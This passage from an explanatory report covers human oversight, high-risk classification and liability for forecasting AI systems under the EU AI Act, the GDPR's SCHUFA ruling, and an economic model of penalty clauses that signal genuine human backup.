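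Article 14 calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, but not for a replacement forecast. The false zeros in Australia showed that software can keep acting on a figure after the forecast behind it has failed. A model could arguably satisfy Article 14 by stopping safely and still leave the hospital without a replacement, so the deployer still has to arrange and test a fallback.

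### What the deployer has to add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover much of what makes it fair to hold an operator accountable. They don't explicitly include time to check a forecast or protection after a reasonable mistake, although "support" could cover both.

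Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, and then the distributor and the national authority.

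The duty to suspend applies regardless of how good the fallback is, unlike the stopping threshold worked out earlier. A hospital may therefore have to suspend a suspect model and rely on a fallback it has never tested, which is a strong reason to hold drills before the rules apply.

A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that connects the wrong laboratory field to a risk model therefore can't put all the blame on the provider.

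Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be too short for faults that surface slowly, such as the input errors in Texas. An automatic log may also record that a nurse changed a score but not why, so a deployer should log the reasons too and keep them as long as the scores.

### Which forecasts count as high-risk?

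A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law. According to *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for electricity, telecoms and other networks, this covers AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. For example, a model that predicts sepsis could be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment.

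The second way a system can be classified as high-risk is through Annex III of the Act, which gives an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each use. Even in final form, the guidelines would not bind the courts. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July.

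The examples below come mainly from two Commission pages based on the draft, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* and the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

| What the system forecasts | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's sales of each product | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| Electricity demand | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Sewer overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component of the water supply |
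| Where wildfires may spread, as general information | No | It has no link to sending out crews |
| Where a wildfire will spread, with automatic dispatch or clear staffing advice | Yes | It helps decide when and where crews go |
| How long patients will take to heal, for planning beds | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| Whether a person will repay a loan | Yes | It measures creditworthiness |
| Whether a particular person will reoffend | Yes | It is a listed police use |

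The two wildfire systems could use the same model, but one becomes high-risk because its forecast leads directly to a decision about where firefighters go. This distinction is sensible because forecasts cause harm through the decisions based on them.

The draft applies that distinction less convincingly to electricity. One of its examples is a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. The European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and lead to supply problems. It still does not class the system as high-risk, because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

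For demand forecasts, the draft explains that other systems handle the core safety functions. This is reasonable if reserves and protective equipment will keep a bad forecast from causing harm, but less so where market software starts and stops power plants according to the forecast, as in California. A European grid company that worked the same way could run its demand model without any duty under Article 14.

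Systems that detect anomalies in grid data are high-risk when they monitor the grid and support decisions on critical functions such as stability or shutdown, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and uses them as extra information for a decision. One control-room screen could easily be used in both ways, so a company would struggle to classify it from these examples.

Spain's VioGén assesses a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, which the EU AI Act lists as a high-risk police use. But the Act covers only AI systems, which must infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Software that only adds up points according to fixed rules may fall outside the Act, even though a woman's protection depends just as much on its score.

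### Adding a person does not change the class

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules by having a person approve every output. A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be a reason to exempt them.

Systems that have little influence on a decision may be exempt if they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. Human involvement can help show that a system's task fits one of these exemptions. But a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case goes beyond preparation, even if a person makes the final decision.

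A provider cannot claim any of the exemptions for a use on the Annex III list if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The definition expressly includes predictions about someone's health, reliability, behaviour or economic situation, so a forecast that an identified person will reoffend or default on a loan is very likely to be profiling.

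The draft also treats several programs as one system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, so splitting a system into parts doesn't avoid the requirements. For example, one program might turn an applicant's records into a risk score, a second might rank the scores, and a third might recommend whom to refuse. This rule suits forecasting, where each part of a chain can look harmless by itself.

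A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing how it uses a model. Suppose a hospital buys a model that estimates healing times for bed planning, then uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Emergency triage is a listed high-risk use, so the new use would make the system high-risk and the hospital would have to meet the provider's obligations. A deployer also takes on these obligations if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. An organisation that retrains a bought model on its own data should check whether this counts as a substantial modification.

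### When the rules start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

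One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement, which matters when the requirement is worded as vaguely as "effectively overseen". The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

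Under the draft guidelines, a system that was in service before the cut-off date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A model owner who updates a credit model every few months will have to decide each time whether the change is significant, and should record the reasons.

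### When a score is itself a decision

European data-protection law applies to some forecasts about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

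When one company produces a forecast and another acts on it, it can be unclear which of them makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in a German case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

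OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how much each counted, saying these were trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

The German court that referred the case saw that this argument would leave OQ unable to get the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information. The lender would have to provide it but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

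The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is automated decision-making if lenders rely heavily on it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, the difficulty was whether a score counts as a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers refusals of credit. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

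In the SCHUFA case, a person's involvement at the bank did not change the result, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Suppose staff at two lenders review every low score. Staff at the first refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants, while staff at the second check each applicant's income and employment and refuse 600. The first lender closely resembles the one in the SCHUFA case, and the second probably doesn't. The outcome for a lender that refused 850 would be much harder to predict.

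Whether or not the score was right, someone who has been refused a loan needs an explanation, and only the agency can give most of it.

The ruling helps only people who are the subject of a decision. A household that loses power because of a bad demand forecast can't use Article 22, since nobody made a decision about that household. The AI Act takes a similar approach to credit. Its draft guidelines class a credit agency's scoring system as high-risk even when a different company uses the scores.

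The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the proposal would replace a general ban on fully automated decisions with easier rules for making them. By spring 2026, a draft compromise between the member states had dropped the change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. The draft was not final law, so lenders and credit agencies still have reason to follow the negotiations.

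### Rules that name a person

Articles 14 and 26 describe what an overseer must be able to do, but they don't divide the work among an operator, a model owner and a manager. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models such as those behind chatbots, does require providers to allocate responsibilities for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

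The Code also requires providers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the supervision of the company's management. Although the Code doesn't apply to ordinary forecasters, this requirement is the most useful part for a forecasting organisation because it makes managers responsible for providing the resources each role needs. A grid company could copy it by approving a model owner's testing budget before naming the owner.

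Rules for a single field can specify more exactly how people may intervene. Australia's procedure for wind and solar forecasts specifies who may withdraw a forecast immediately and what replaces it. Spain's police instruction specifies in which direction officers may change a risk level.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems as different as those for exam grading and water pressure, so it can't set detailed rules for each. It doesn't specify whether a nurse may stop a hospital's automated alerts at night without calling a doctor, or how long they may stay off. The hospital has to answer such questions in its own procedures, and an inspector checking whether the oversight is real should probably start by reading them.

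### Who pays for the harm?

A duty to provide oversight doesn't by itself compensate anyone. Suppose a provider's update makes a hospital's model miss patients with sepsis, and a patient treated too late sues the provider. The patient would normally have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Both are difficult to prove when the evidence is inside a model that the provider controls.

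The new EU Product Liability Directive makes it easier to prove a claim against a company. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains that companies have duties to disclose evidence, and that courts may presume a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company shows otherwise. One of these presumptions applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

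If the patient obtained such a presumption, the provider would have to produce evidence to rebut it. Version numbers, saved inputs and test results would then be valuable to the provider as well as the patient. A provider that had kept version 4.1 could run it on the patient's data and show whether the update had changed the score. It would be harder to show that the update was harmless if the provider had overwritten the old version.

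The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to the problems of proof AI creates. It withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports no planned successor. Companies therefore have to divide much of the risk between themselves by contract. A deployer might require the provider to pay a fixed sum if a forecast fails and the promised human backup doesn't catch it.

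### Is the power to override real?

An inspector can check that a hospital has named and trained an overseer much more easily than whether that person would notice a bad score and change it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that this is enough. But a hospital could produce the same chart even if the overseer approved every score without reading it.

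Bauer's paper, published in September 2026, models a market response to this problem. A provider that keeps skilled people behind its AI can promise a large payment if the service fails, but one that only pretends to have them can't afford the same promise because it will fail more often. Clients can therefore use the promise to distinguish the two kinds of provider, which economists call separation.

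For separation to work, the promised payment has to be large enough. Suppose a job is worth €100,000 to a client, but the client can prove only half of all failures. The payment has to be at least €200,000, or twice the loss, for the client to come out even on average. In Bauer's notation, a payment *L* on a job worth *v* must satisfy

*L* ≥ *v* ÷ θ,

where θ is the chance that the client can prove a failure. That chance falls when the AI that checks the work is built on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, because both tend to make the same mistakes. The provider also has to be able to afford the payment, and a court has to be willing to enforce it.

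Courts often refuse to enforce a payment far above the actual loss. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 *Cavendish* ruling, an English court should refuse only if the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party receiving it. Bauer assumes that keeping a capable human backup could be such an interest, and that a court would recognise it only where promises of this type can separate good providers from bad ones.

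This makes the argument circular. Large promises work only if people expect courts to enforce them, and in the model courts enforce them only where they work. If *m* is the multiple of the loss that the market expects courts to enforce, the next expected multiple is

1 + λ*F*(*m*).

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is enough for separation, and λ is the most that courts will add to plain compensation. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, so the multiple can range from 1 to 4.

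Suppose the market expects a multiple of 2. Bauer's figures imply that about 46 percent of cases then qualify, so the average enforceable multiple becomes 1 + 3 × 0.46, or 2.38. Expectations rise, more cases qualify, and the multiple climbs to 4. If the market starts by expecting less than 1.77, the multiple falls instead. At 1.5, for example, almost no cases qualify and the average drops to about 1.02. Expectations then fall to 1, where courts enforce only plain compensation and no promise can prove that the human backup exists.

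A temporary shock can therefore have lasting effects. In one simulation, an insurance withdrawal cuts what a provider could pay from 5 times the value of the job to 1.5 times. The multiple recovers if the insurance returns after one period, but if the insurance is missing for three periods or more, expectations fall below 1.77 and keep falling even after it returns. In a run where insurance was missing for twenty periods, the multiple was still 1 thirty periods after the insurance returned. Random changes in contract practice could eventually raise it again, but the expected wait is extremely long unless those changes are large.

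Bauer checked the central logical steps with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs, so those conclusions follow from the assumptions. The check does not show that the assumptions describe real courts. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup skill as a legitimate interest under *Cavendish*, and chose the numbers to fit legal sources instead of estimating them from contracts. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which the paper discloses.

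The model doesn't apply where anyone can check the result with certainty. A demand forecast comes close to that, because the meters show the error the next day. A decision to detain someone is much harder to check, as the bail research showed, so the model fits it better. But even for a demand forecast, the meters don't show whether the operator had a fair chance to correct it.

The paper also points to a cheaper alternative, in which the contract makes the oversight itself part of the service. The law on penalties limits what a party must pay for breaking a contract, but has much less effect on what the parties agree to do in the first place. For example, a hospital could pay a monthly fee for a trained reviewer and a quarterly shutdown drill, and withhold it if the provider doesn't supply them. Bauer argues that the harm done by courts refusing to enforce large penalties is therefore at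 most the cost of drafting such terms.

Inspectors can test some of this directly by asking an operator to change a forecast and checking whether the new figure reaches the software that makes the decision. One success is weak evidence, since a control that works nine times in ten has a 35 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row and a 4 percent chance of passing 30. Testing whether the operator notices bad forecasts takes longer, because inspectors have to plant errors.
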